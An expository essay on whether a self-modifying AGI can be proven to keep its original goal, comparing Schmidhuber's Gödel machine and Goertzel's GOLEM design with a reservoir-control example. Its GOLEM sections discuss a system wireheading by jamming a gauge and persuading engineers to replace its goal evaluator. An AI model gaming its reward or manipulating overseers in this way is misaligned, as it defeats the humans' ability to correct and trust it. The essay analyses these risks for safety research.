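# Can an artificial general intelligence be proven in advance to stay near its initial goal?

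## The question, and what a proof of lasting goals would have to contain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can pursue goals competently across most domains in which people can. Programming is one of those domains, so an AGI could probably rewrite its own code, change its own goals or build a machine to replace it. All of these count as self-modification, and the resulting version is the successor. Some researchers have hoped to determine by mathematical proof, before anyone switches on the first version, whether the thousandth would still pursue the goal the designers chose for the first.

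In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (October 2010), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who co-founded the open-source AGI project OpenCog, asked whether anyone could design an AGI and prove, before it runs, that it will always stay close to its initial goal. The proof could rely on "certain reasonable assumptions about physics and its environment". He very much doubted that this was possible, except for a fictitious AGI that nobody can build because it needs infeasible amounts of computation. He put his own GOLEM design in that class.

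### The dispute over "provably Friendly" AI

Goertzel was answering commenters influenced by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute used the word "Friendly" for an AI whose goals are safe for people, and the commenters had told Goertzel that building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially killing everybody. He had held the title of Director of Research at the institute and still advised it. He called the commenters' position the Scary Idea and, finding no careful argument for it in print, put one together himself. The argument starts from the premise that few possible minds are friendly to humans. It adds that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with slightly wrong values may be as bad as one with very wrong values. It also assumes that an AGI may improve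 itself very fast once it reaches a certain level, and that one doing so from an unproven design will probably end up with no regard for people. Goertzel granted that the Scary Idea follows from these premises, but he rejected most of them.

That argument concerns whether a proof is necessary. Goertzel also doubted that one is possible, because physicists may revise the physics that the proof assumes and nobody knows how to turn "safety" into a mathematically precise goal. He also suspected that high intelligence on realistic hardware requires "a nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability". But unpredictability only blocks proofs of properties that depend on the unpredictable details. For example, a programmer can prove that a strong chess program will make only legal moves, even though nobody can predict its next move. Whether an AGI's goal depends on the unpredictable details is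 an open question.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had a narrower proof in mind than the commenters did. Goertzel had quoted his description seven months earlier, in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010). The proof would cover only the AI's reasoning, which happens inside a processor, where events are highly deterministic. It would not show that anything good happens in the physical universe. It would show roughly that the AI will try to maximise a certain goal function given its beliefs, and that "it will provably preserve this entire property (including this clause) as it self-modifies".

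Each version has to guarantee that its successor will have the same goal and will give this same guarantee about the version after it. If the first version guaranteed only that its immediate successor has the same goal, that successor might fail to preserve it in the next version, and the goal could be lost after two steps.

MIRI caused some of the confusion itself. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) explains that MIRI's staff try to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly", but a later addition lists places where Yudkowsky had used very similar ones. The piece sums up MIRI's view as being that a design with a proof might work and a design without one definitely won't. It argues well that a proof doesn't guarantee success, since both the proof and the statement it establishes can contain mistakes, but it gives no argument that a design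 without a proof will fail.

In the March post, Goertzel called a system *steadfast* if its goals stay the same for a long time and it keeps working towards them. He later widened the definition to include a system that stops acting altogether. The addition is sensible because stopping is often the safest way to fail, but it also makes the property easy to satisfy, since a machine that never does anything is perfectly steadfast. In March, Goertzel thought that a steadfastness proof for a serious AGI was probably not that hard if some parts of the design stay fixed. He conjectured a theorem but did not prove it. The theorem assumes that the component that scores outcomes against the goal does its job and that nobody interferes with the hardware.

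### Same goal, competent action, good results

A program that runs the gates of a reservoir might have a goal that weighs protecting the valley below from floods against storing water for the summer. After the program has modified itself for ten years, someone might claim that it still weighs the two as it did at the start, that it pursues them competently, or that it has made the people in the valley better off.

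One of these claims can be true while another is false. The program might keep its goal but misread a storm and flood the valley. It might also serve its goal with great skill and kill every fish in the river, because the goal didn't include protecting them. And a program that started with a bad goal could do more good by drifting away from it. Yudkowsky's theorem would prove the first claim but only a small part of the second, that the program tries to achieve its goal given what it believes. It would not prove that those beliefs are true or that the original goal was wise.

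In March 2010, Goertzel similarly distinguished the problem of expressing "beneficialness" as a goal from the problem of keeping a goal once it is there. He suspected that the hardest part lay somewhere between the two, because the details of a goal may have to change to preserve its spirit as the world changes and the system learns more, and the spirit of a goal is very subjective.

### Why a changing system is harder

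To verify a fixed program, people specify a property and try to prove that the program has it. But the later versions of a self-modifying system do not exist when the proof has to be ready, and a more capable system may write them in ways its designers would not have thought of. The proof must therefore cover the procedure by which each version approves the next. In outline, it is an induction showing that the first version has the property and that any version with the property creates only successors that have it too.

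The risk of error also accumulates. Suppose each self-modification carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal. The goal then has about a 37% chance of surviving a million modifications and practically no chance of surviving a billion. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave this accumulated risk, rather than a desire for absolute safety, as his reason for wanting something like proof. Statistical testing does not suit changes that can cause a catastrophe, because it always leaves some risk at each step. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below one in a billion, for example, takes about three billion tests without a failure.

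Proving each change safe removes the risk that builds up as a system modifies itself. If the axioms are true, the thousandth proof is as safe as the first. But all the proofs share the risk that the axioms or the statement were wrong from the beginning, in which case every change may be unsafe. Proof is worth the effort for a system that will change itself a billion times, but much less obviously so for one that will change itself twice.

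### The form of the theorem

Write G(t) for the system's goal at time t, and let "dist" be some numerical measure of how far apart two goals are. Goertzel's question then asks for a theorem of this form:

$$\text{If } A, \text{ then } \Pr\big[\,\mathrm{dist}(G(t), G(0)) \le d \ \text{ for every } t\,\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

This means that if assumptions A hold for the hardware and the environment, then with probability at least 1 − δ the goal never gets further than d from where it started. The version with certainty omits "with probability at least 1 − δ". Each symbol involves a choice that the formula leaves unstated, as the reservoir example shows.

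Suppose the program scores each day from 0 to 1 for both flood safety and stored water, and adds the two scores with weights w and 1 − w. If it releases water, the day scores 1 for safety and 0 for storage. If it holds the water when the chance of a flood is r, the expected scores are 1 − r and 1, so holding is better whenever r is below 1/w − 1. The first version has w = 0.7, so it holds the water up to a flood risk of 43%. A successor with w = 0.6 holds it up to 67%.

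How far the goal has moved depends on the measure. The difference in weights is 0.1. The share of days on which the two versions act differently is perhaps 0.001, if the risk falls between 43% and 67% on one day in a thousand. The largest expected loss on any one day, as scored by the original goal, is about 0.17. With d set at 0.05, the successor passes by the second measure and fails by the other two. But the second measure misses what people in the valley care about, since the rare day of disagreement is the day of the storm. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) warned that a system can look stable by the chosen measure while it drifts in ways that the measure ignores.

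The notation G(t) assumes that the system has an identifiable goal. In the reservoir program, that goal is a number in a file. In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), Goertzel distinguishes a goal that a system merely stores from one that it *possesses*, which the rest of the system would regenerate if someone deleted the stored copy. He thinks most current AI systems would not regenerate a deleted goal. A proof that the stored goal never changes would not show that it still controls what the system does.

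It also matters whether "for every t" goes inside or outside the probability. A program that pursues a wrong goal on one random day in a thousand has a 99.9% chance of being on course on any given date, but it will almost certainly go astray at least once in ten years.

It is also easy to prove something about the wrong distance. The 2024 paper proposes a "metagoal", a goal about goals, which directs the system to make each change of goal at most c times the size of the last, where c is below 1. If the first change has size s, all the changes together cannot exceed s/(1 − c), so the goal would stay within that distance of G(0). But Goertzel expects random disturbances to keep the changes from dying out, so he argues instead, in a sketch rather than a full proof, that the system settles on average into one stable distribution of states, whatever state it starts from. This does not answer the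 2010 question, because a system that began with the opposite goal would settle into the same distribution. Its goals would be stable, but they would not depend on G(0). Goertzel does not claim more than he shows. He is looking for ways to bias a system's development, and he writes that the challenge will not be "fully solvable in any general and realistic way".

Goertzel's 2026 framework comes closer, because it measures distance from the intended goal directly. He argues that total drift stays under a fixed ceiling, however many modifications accumulate, as long as repair between changes reduces that distance by more than the next round of change and damage adds. If repair falls behind, the goal can vanish in a finite number of steps, each of which looks harmless. The condition on repair belongs in A, and Goertzel wants the system to check it before every change. A proof in advance would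 have to show that the condition will keep holding. One reader objected that such a mechanism cannot tell damage from a justified change of mind, and so might restore a goal that deserved revision, an objection that applies to any small d.

### What counts as a proof, and what it costs

A *formal system* is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, exact enough that a machine can check every step. It is *sound* if it never proves anything false. In a 2005 remark that MIRI reprints, Yudkowsky argued that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the system is consistent. This holds for proofs that a machine has checked, but people can miss errors. For example, MIRI describes a 2007 digital signature scheme whose four-page security proof contained an error that went unnoticed until other researchers broke the scheme.

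A *certificate* is a proof that comes with a program, or with a change to a program, and that a simple checker can verify. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but one multiplication confirms that they are 83 and 97. Certificates are therefore attractive for self-modifying systems, because a small checker that people understand could screen the changes that a far more capable program proposes.

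A proof checker cannot determine whether people chose the right property to prove. The *specification*, which is the precise statement of that property, can leave out what matters. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could invert his encryption system only by factoring a large number, which cryptographers assumed to be hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen text. Rabin's proof was correct, but its specification did not cover that attack.

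Two kinds of obstacle can prevent us from finding a proof. A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers it correctly in every instance. The classic example is whether a given program will ever stop. Many programs clearly do stop, though, and a designer can choose one of those. A problem is *intractable* if it can be solved in principle, but the time or memory required grows too fast to be practical. For example, take a logical formula with n variables, each true or false, and ask whether any assignment makes the whole formula true. Testing one assignment is quick, but there are 2ⁿ of them, and with 300 variables that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

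This satisfiability problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. (A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.) Nobody knows whether such a method exists. Many results in the field also relied on a stronger conjecture, that the worst cases of satisfiability need exponential time, but this has been refuted, as Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. The refutation has no obvious practical effect. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer's memory. He also found that the statement verified by the proof checker was correct but weaker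 than the theorem in the paper. NP-hardness is therefore a reason to expect trouble with large worst cases, but it does not rule out a proof that takes little computation for a system designed with the proof in mind.

Anyone who claims to have proved that goals will last, or that no such proof is possible, owes an answer to four questions:

1. What exactly did they prove? "The stored goal never changes" and "the system never acts against its first goal" are different theorems.
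2. About which system? It may be a mathematical idealisation, a program that runs, or every program there could be.
3. Under which assumptions about the hardware and the world, and can anyone check them?
4. At what cost in computation, both to find the proof and to run the system it describes? Goertzel's exception for designs that nobody can build turns on this question alone.

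## The Gödel machine: a program that must prove each change to itself

Seven years before Goertzel asked his question, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that can replace any part of its own software, including the part that looks for proofs, but only after proving that the replacement is worth making. Jürgen Schmidhuber worked at IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Switzerland, and last revised the paper in 2006. Because the machine's proofs are about the machine itself, he named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how a formula of arithmetic can refer to itself.

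### From a candidate rewrite to a switch

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. The initial policy, e(1), interacts with the outside world and can be any existing method, such as a learning algorithm that adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward. The proof searcher looks for improvements to all of the software, including itself. Together they make up p(1), the software at time step 1. At the reservoir, e(1) would open and close the gates while the proof searcher searched in the background for better ways to control them.

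A utility function u gives the machine its goal. Schmidhuber's typical choice is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\Big]$$

Here s is the content of the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, r(τ) is the reward that arrives at step τ, and E_μ is the average over the ways the environment might respond. Computation, including the search for proofs, can delay reward, so u takes that time into account.

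A rewrite then comes about as follows:

1. The proof searcher writes a candidate rewrite into a reserved part of memory. This is a program named *switchprog*, and it may change a single line of the software or overwrite nearly all of it.
2. The searcher builds a proof line by line. It can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording the observed content of some part of memory. An invalid step therefore can't get in.
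3. The searcher tests whether the last line is a *target theorem*, which states that running switchprog at a given time t₁ has higher utility than carrying on without it.
4. If it is, and t₁ is still far enough ahead, the machine sets a bit named *switchbit* from 0 to 1, waits until t₁ has come, and hands control to switchprog.

In symbols, the target theorem compares two versions of the same moment that differ in one bit:

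$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

The sign ⊕ means "with this bit set to the following value". The time t₁ must be in the future because checking takes time, and the inequality must hold when the switch happens. Some values in memory, such as the address of the current instruction, change while the machine reads them, so the recording instruction first checks whether the value will stay constant and does nothing if it won't.

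### What the axioms describe

To prove anything about its future, the machine needs axioms about everything that affects that future. Schmidhuber divides them into six groups:

- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next.
- **Rewards and costs:** what computations and outputs cost, and which inputs count as reward or punishment.
- **Environment:** whatever the designers know about how the world responds to the machine's outputs.
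- **Uncertainty and calculation:** the usual axioms of arithmetic, probability and statistics, and rules for handling strings of symbols.
- **Initial state:** the content of memory at step 1, including the code p(1).
- **Utility:** the function u itself.

One of his examples is a hardware axiom about the instruction pointer, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. Suppose that it occupies the first 64 bits of memory and that bit 65 signals a jump to some other address. Then, with "num" for the number that a string of bits encodes:

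$$\forall t\,\forall n:\ \big[\,0<n<2^{64}-1\ \wedge\ 1<t<T\ \wedge\ \mathrm{num}(s_{1:64}(t))=n\ \wedge\ s_{65}(t)=0\,\big]\ \to\ \mathrm{num}(s_{1:64}(t+1))=n+1$$

In words, the pointer moves on by one at each step unless it is about to overflow or the program calls for a jump. With enough axioms of this kind, the machine can work out what any program would do on its hardware, including its own proof searcher. The axioms are part of p(1) and also describe p(1). This is possible because a program can contain a complete description of itself, just as some short programs print their own text.

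The environment axioms are the hard part. An engineer could copy the hardware axioms for the reservoir from the processor's manual, but has no comparable source for the river's behavior. Schmidhuber allows the axioms to assume anything from a fully predictable world to one that follows some unknown computable probability distribution. The second assumption is weaker and so more likely to be true, but it lets the machine prove fewer rewrites useful.

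### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is meant to show that a machine that takes the first improvement it can prove would not do better by waiting for another. The theorem covers any utility function that can be written down formally, provided the axioms are consistent. If the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved the target theorem, then the utility of running it now is higher than the utility of waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

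The proof is a few lines long. At t₁ the machine can run switchprog or carry on, which lets the searcher keep searching. The utility of carrying on therefore includes any better rewrite the searcher would find later. Suppose the machine's utility would be 100 if it never changed and 110 with the present switchprog, but the searcher would find a rewrite worth 500 within the hour. Carrying on is then worth almost 500, so the target theorem for the present switchprog is false and a sound formal system will not prove it.

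The optimality theorem therefore does little more than restate the target theorem, and all the difficulty lies in proving that theorem. To do so, the machine must put an upper bound on the value of anything its search might still find.

Whether a rewrite is "optimal" also depends on the machine's utility function, axioms, remaining time and memory, and proof searcher. If the searcher would need a thousand years to find the rewrite worth 500, the one worth 110 counts as globally optimal.

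Schmidhuber's assumption of consistency is not quite enough, either. Axioms can be false without contradicting one another, and the argument works only if the target theorem is true. For example, a false axiom that the river never rises above four metres might contradict none of the other axioms. From it the machine might correctly deduce that it should delete the emergency routine for a five-metre flood to save memory.

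### What becomes of the goal

Switchprog may overwrite almost any part of the software, including the utility function u. Schmidhuber argues that the machine still can't switch to a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards for nothing, because it uses its current utility function to compare the futures with and without the switch. It can change its goal only if it first proves that the change is useful by the old goal. Usually it won't be useful, since a successor that pursues something else will tend to achieve less of what the old goal rewards.

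But sometimes changing the goal will be useful by the original goal. Suppose the reservoir program has w = 0.7, and the valley's council will build a second spillway if the program permanently lowers w to 0.6. On an ordinary day with a flood risk of 1%, holding the water scores 0.993 by the original goal. If the spillway halves the risk, holding scores 0.9965, a gain of about 3.5 over a thousand days. The change loses at most 0.17 on the one day in a thousand when the two versions act differently. If the axioms include the council's promise and allow no better option, the machine can prove that the change is useful, and will make it.

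The weight has now moved by 0.1, twice the limit of 0.05 in the earlier example, even though the machine has followed its rules throughout. The machine evaluates later rewrites using the new weight, which gives it no reason to return to the old one.

Schmidhuber stresses that a proof of the target theorem covers all the later self-changes that the present one prepares, because it compares whole futures. So if the axioms are true, the first rewrite has better expected results under the original goal than carrying on without it, even after counting everything that the successors will do. Because this holds only on average, a rewrite with a one-in-a-thousand chance of scrambling the goal can pass if the other 999 cases bring enough reward.

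A successor also does not have to be another Gödel machine. Yudkowsky wanted each version to pass the guarantee on to the next, whereas a Gödel machine keeps it only if doing so earns more reward. Schmidhuber expects most rewrites to keep the proof search, perhaps in a faster form. But he notes that if the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it may delete its proof searcher as a waste of time.

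A designer who wants the goal to stay fixed could add to u a heavy penalty for any future in which the stored goal differs from the original. Schmidhuber's framework allows this because it accepts any formalisable utility function, including one that scores the worst case instead of the average. The target theorems would then concern goal preservation directly, but they would probably be much harder to prove, because the machine would have to rule out a change of goal at every later step.

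He also offers a relaxed target theorem, under which a rewrite only has to be no worse than continuing without it. This would let the machine change its goal to favor some outcomes over others that the present goal ranks equally. The reservoir program could acquire a preference about fish, for example, as long as it never gave up flood safety or stored water to satisfy that preference.

The proof requirement also leaves a gap, because it applies to switchprog but not to what e(1) does. If e(1) is a learning algorithm, everything it learns changes its behaviour without proof of a target theorem. If e(1) found a way to build a second machine with other goals, the design would not stop it.

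### Improvements that the machine passes up

Schmidhuber grants that the machine will ignore some useful changes. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, which can include target theorems. For some environments and utility functions, the machine never proves any target theorem. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, compares such cases to Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program's outputs have a given non-trivial property. In the earlier paper, he had answered that theorems about infinite domains hardly matter to a machine that meets a limited number of events in a limited life.

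The machine also misses changes whose proofs take more time or memory than it has. Schmidhuber is not troubled by these limits, because he thinks that people can't do much either when no proof exists. His argument seems too hasty, since people adopt new medicines and software based on trials, without a proof that they will help. Later systems named after the Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, also rely on tests.

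These limits do not endanger the goal. A machine that fails to prove anything leaves its software unchanged, with u intact. But it also doesn't improve, so unless e(1) was already an AGI or can learn to become one, the machine keeps its goal but is not an AGI.

Some target theorems should be easy to prove, since the machine only has to show which of two utilities is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes almost no time to carry out. In another example, pressing a lever brings the maximum reward, but e(1) begins with a very long set-up phase. A short proof shows that the machine should stop preparing and press the lever.

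Even the first of these is in doubt. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) argued that a Gödel machine may be unable to prove of any change that it is better than continuing unchanged, because results such as Löb's theorem keep the machine from proving that its own proof system is trustworthy. This objection doesn't seem to apply to the lever, since every step of delay loses reward regardless of what the searcher might find later.

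### What the search costs

Schmidhuber's searcher tries out *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs, rather than individual proofs, because even a proof of a million lines may follow a pattern that a short program can generate. It runs them by *universal search*, a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973, which gives a technique of l bits a 2⁻ˡ share of the computing time.

The search proceeds in phases, and each phase has twice the time budget of the one before. In phase i, a technique of l bits may run for 2ⁱ × 2⁻ˡ steps before the searcher cuts it off and tries the next. A technique that needs t steps therefore finishes only when 2ⁱ has reached 2ˡ × t. All the techniques in a phase together use at most about 2ⁱ steps, so the whole search costs roughly 2ˡ times what the successful technique would have cost on its own. For a technique that runs for one millisecond, the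 figures are these:

| Length of the technique | Factor | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 10⁶ | 17 minutes |
| 50 bits | about 10¹⁵ | 36,000 years |
| 100 bits | about 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

In a language with 32 instructions, a 50-bit program can hold only ten instructions. A million processors working in parallel would cut the 36,000 years to about two weeks, but would still need billions of years for 100 bits.

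Schmidhuber proves that this search is optimal in the sense of O-notation, which omits constant factors, however large. If some technique solves problems of difficulty k in f(k) steps, the search needs at most a constant times f(k). That constant is the factor in the table, and it doesn't grow with k.

Schmidhuber knows this. He complains that earlier universal methods have constants far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in their running times and can never remove them, because their search procedures are fixed. A Gödel machine could remove the constant by rewriting its searcher, but the original searcher has to find the first such rewrite at its original speed. After a success, the searcher can spend half its time on techniques that build on the one that worked, which may make later proofs faster to find.

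These figures apply to one particular searcher, but the optimality theorem holds for any other. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which useful theorems people should supply at the start, so that the machine doesn't have to rediscover them. Large language models offer another way to avoid universal search. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, points out that they can now propose changes to a program and supply the certificates for them. Such a prover would make the table irrelevant for many proofs, but a target theorem would still have to cover everything the machine will do for the rest of its lifetime.

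The Gödel machine therefore doesn't quite fit Goertzel's exception for designs that need infeasible amounts of computation. It can run on an ordinary computer from the start, with e(1) doing useful work, but proving its first improvement may be infeasible.

### Hardware that errs at random

The main design assumes that the axioms describe the hardware exactly, so a single accidental bit flip makes them false. Schmidhuber calls it straightforward to extend the design to hardware that behaves randomly. The machine would include the hardware in its calculation of expected reward, and its proof checker would have to allow for there being "no such thing as a certain theorem". At best, a statement would be true with some probability. He thinks this may be the most realistic approach, since all physical hardware makes errors, but he only sketches it briefly and does not work out an optimality theorem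 with an error rate.

The change matters because it makes a long proof less reliable than a short one. If each step has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of error, a million-step proof has about a 0.1% chance of containing one. Checking the proof again on separate hardware would greatly reduce that risk.

Damage to the stored utility function is worse, because the machine would evaluate every later rewrite with the damaged version, which would usually score a return to the original goal as a loss. A designer could keep several copies of u and compare them, but switchprog may overwrite those too if the machine proves that doing so is useful.

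### Attempts to build one

Eight years after the first version of the design, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, wrote that to their knowledge nobody had fully implemented it. They had found the original specification awkward to program because it counts future time steps where a program needs to know which instructions come next, doesn't spell out the link between switchbit and switchprog, and leaves open how to store the model of the environment. Their new version uses *continuations*, explicit descriptions of what a program will do next. The machine compares the continuation "wait until t, then run switchprog" with "proceed as usual".

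Their formula evaluates future states with the machine's current utility function, even states in which its code has changed. Otherwise, they warn, the machine could rewrite its utility function in arbitrary ways. The model of the environment, by contrast, comes from the future state, so that the machine can use what it will have learned by then. As written, this seems to let a switchprog score well under the current utility function by replacing the model with a falsely optimistic one, because the calculation would use that model.

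Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe adding a proof searcher to an existing program as "always harmless", because the searcher only uses a fixed share of the processor, say half, until it finds a rewrite, and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. The claim is fair for the time before the first rewrite. After that, whether the searcher is harmless depends on the axioms and the utility function u, and they caution that a badly chosen u leads the machine towards a poor program.

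Work on the Gödel machine was still unfinished in October 2013. In MIRI's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink presented Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change its own variables and its record of pending calls. It could interrupt itself to do this about 50 million times a second on an average desktop computer. Steunebrink considered that part of the problem solved. He was still working on a description of the system's rules that a program inside it could reason about, and he didn't know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that included the prover itself. He was not too optimistic that anyone could simply program a Gödel machine, start it and wait, and he was also working on systems that people would raise and test more like children.

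In 2026 Amin presented a small working system that proves much less than a Gödel machine would and is not an attempt at one. It is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and it can change its own rules while it runs. Each change needs a proof, accepted by the proof checker Lean, that the new rules only extend the old ones. For example, the system accepts a rule that makes a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4), which had no meaning before, now gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof for it exists. The acceptance test can also change, but only through another test one level up. The proofs concern only what the interpreter does with programs, so they need no model of an environment and no estimate of future reward.

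## GOLEM: keeping goals by fixing part of the design

In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, Goertzel (2008) used the term *goal drift* for unintended changes in a system's goals that arise as side effects of repeated revisions to its code. Two years later he sketched a design to prevent it. A Gödel machine may overwrite its own goal if it can prove that doing so would be beneficial. Goertzel's design instead keeps the goal in a separate component and lets the system replace only certain other parts.

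He described it in March 2010, in *Chinese Parent Theorem*. The title comes from a friend's joke that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and nag it about its original goals. The design later became GOLEM, short for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) presents it as a frame that engineers could wrap around many AGI systems.

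### One round of self-improvement

The design has seven parts:

| Part | What it does | Can the system replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal evaluator | Scores each possible future world by how well it fulfils the goal | No |
| Historical repository | Stores the system's past states and actions, and what it knows of its past environment | No, but it grows |
| Tester | Checks how well a predictor would have forecast the past | No |
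| Metaprogram | Runs the searches, installs the winners and divides the computing time | No |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely an operating program is to lead to a given future world | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for programs that do well on a given measure | Yes |
| Operating program | Controls what the system does | Yes |

Suppose the reservoir's engineers build such a system, and the repository holds twenty years of rainfall, water levels and gate movements. A round of self-improvement then goes as follows:

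1. The metaprogram divides the computing time between looking for a better predictor, a better operating program and a better searcher.
2. The searcher proposes new predictors. The tester runs each one on the records up to some past date, say the end of 2015, and compares its forecast for 2016 with what happened. The metaprogram installs the most accurate.
3. The searcher proposes new operating programs. For each candidate P, the predictor estimates the probability of each future world W, and the goal evaluator gives that world a score U(W). The metaprogram installs the candidate with the highest expected score:

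$$\mathrm{value}(P) = \sum_W \Pr(W \mid P)\,U(W)$$

4. The metaprogram also compares searchers by the value of the programs they find, and keeps the best one for the next round.

None of these steps requires a proof. GOLEM can therefore make improvements that a Gödel machine would not make without one, but it can also make mistakes.

### Why the goal should persist

The future worlds that the evaluator scores include the system's own internal state, so Goertzel can make the survival of the architecture in the table part of the goal. Suppose a future scores between 0 and 1 for flood safety and stored water, and loses 0.5 if the architecture is gone. The present operating program has a value of 0.90. A candidate would run the gates better and score 0.95, but it might disable the tester to free memory. If the predictor estimates an 80% chance of that, the candidate's value falls to 0.55 and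 the metaprogram rejects it.

The informal argument is by induction. While the architecture is intact, the metaprogram favours operating programs that keep it intact. The architecture should therefore still be intact in the next round, with the same evaluator and so the same goal. Goertzel thought one could very likely prove this if the evaluator works as intended and nobody tampers with the hardware.

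Fixing parts of the design only prevents the metaprogram from replacing them in an ordinary round. The operating program also acts on the outside world, where it might persuade an engineer to install a different evaluator. The system's goal therefore includes the survival of the architecture, which is supposed to keep the metaprogram from choosing an operating program that would do this.

One reader wanted a proof, before anything else, that such a system would not *wirehead* itself, that is, get its reward signal without doing the work. Goertzel replied that it could wirehead only by changing the architecture or the evaluator, so proving that these stay unchanged would be enough. Such a proof would rule out a program that rewrites the evaluator, but not one that gets a high score from it without achieving the goal. If the predictor has learned only to forecast gauge readings, a program that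 jams the water gauge at the ideal level will get an excellent score while the evaluator's code stays unchanged.

### The missing premise

Goertzel wrote in March 2010 that he had got partway through a proof the day before and then turned to more practical matters. The 2014 article still contains only an "informal but careful argument" that GOLEM *may* be able to preserve its goals.

The induction shows at most that the metaprogram installs programs that, according to the predictor, will keep the architecture. To conclude that they will keep it, a proof must also assume that the predictor is accurate about programs that have never run. The tester cannot establish this, because it checks predictors only against records of programs the system has already used. Two predictors may do equally well on twenty years of records and make completely different predictions about a new program that is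 much cleverer than the old ones.

Searching makes this worse. Suppose that a million candidates are equally good and that the predictor's estimate of each has a typical random error of 0.05. The top-rated candidate will look about 0.24 better than it is, because the metaprogram picks the one with the largest overestimate. The metaprogram also rates searchers by the *predicted* value of what they find, so it will favour a searcher that is good at finding programs the predictor overrates.

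A theorem could instead assume a limit on the predictor's error. Let L be the penalty for losing the architecture, and suppose that the predictor's estimate of the chance of losing it is never wrong by more than ε. Suppose also that some completely safe program, such as one that does nothing, is always among the candidates. Any program that beats the safe one can gain at most 1 on the rest of the goal, so its estimated risk can exceed that of the safe program by at most 1/L. Its true risk p then satisfies

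$$p \le \frac{1}{L} + 2\varepsilon$$

The designers can make 1/L as small as they like by raising the penalty. At a penalty of 0.5, the formula guarantees nothing, and the metaprogram would accept a 2% risk of losing the architecture in return for the better gate control in the example. It would not accept that risk at a penalty of a billion. But raising the penalty does not reduce ε. If ε is 0.001, the risk could still be 0.2% in every round, which would give the architecture only an even chance of surviving about 350 rounds.

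A reader of the 2008 post pointed out that a separate goal of preserving the original goal takes resources away from pursuing it. If preserving the original goal is the best way to fulfil it, a competent system will do so anyway. The reader allowed one exception, for situations where abandoning the goal looks deceptively good. That exception is the strongest argument for Goertzel's subgoal, because a predictor that makes mistakes about new programs will produce such situations. Even so, a penalty as large as a billion might lead the reservoir system to spend most of its effort guarding its own computers.

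If the assumption that nobody tampers with the hardware also rules out tampering by engineers whom the system has persuaded to do it, the theorem assumes much of what it should prove. Otherwise, the predictor has to forecast how people will respond to a program that may be more persuasive than anything they have met.

The goal could also change even if the evaluator stays intact. In the version Goertzel found most attractive, the evaluator takes its goal from people through Coherent Aggregated Volition, his proposal for having a computer combine the values of a whole population. Living with a superhuman AGI would change what those people want, so he expected such a system to leave its original goals behind and evolve in some unpredicted direction. When a reader objected that systems with inflexible goals die out in the long run, he tended to agree, and said that he was looking for strategies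 for the medium term.

### Where the cost comes from

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, from October 2010, Goertzel considered GOLEM closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Singularity Institute had made public. He also called it "horribly computationally inefficient" compared with OpenCog, his practical AGI project. In March he had sounded more hopeful, since OpenCog itself could serve as the first predictor and searcher. Both views fit his reply to a reader's question about Gödel machines, in which he said the architecture could be built in a rigorous but infeasible way or with heuristic search, which relies on rules of thumb. He didn't know how strong the assumptions would have to be to prove an interesting theorem about the heuristic version. The rigorous version might have a proof but would take too much computation to run, so a GOLEM that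 someone can build comes without one.

The October post gives no figures, but the system could not score every possible program in every possible future, even in a tiny case. There are about 10²⁴¹ possible programs of 100 bytes, and about 10¹¹⁰ possible versions of the coming year if each day is described only as wet or dry.

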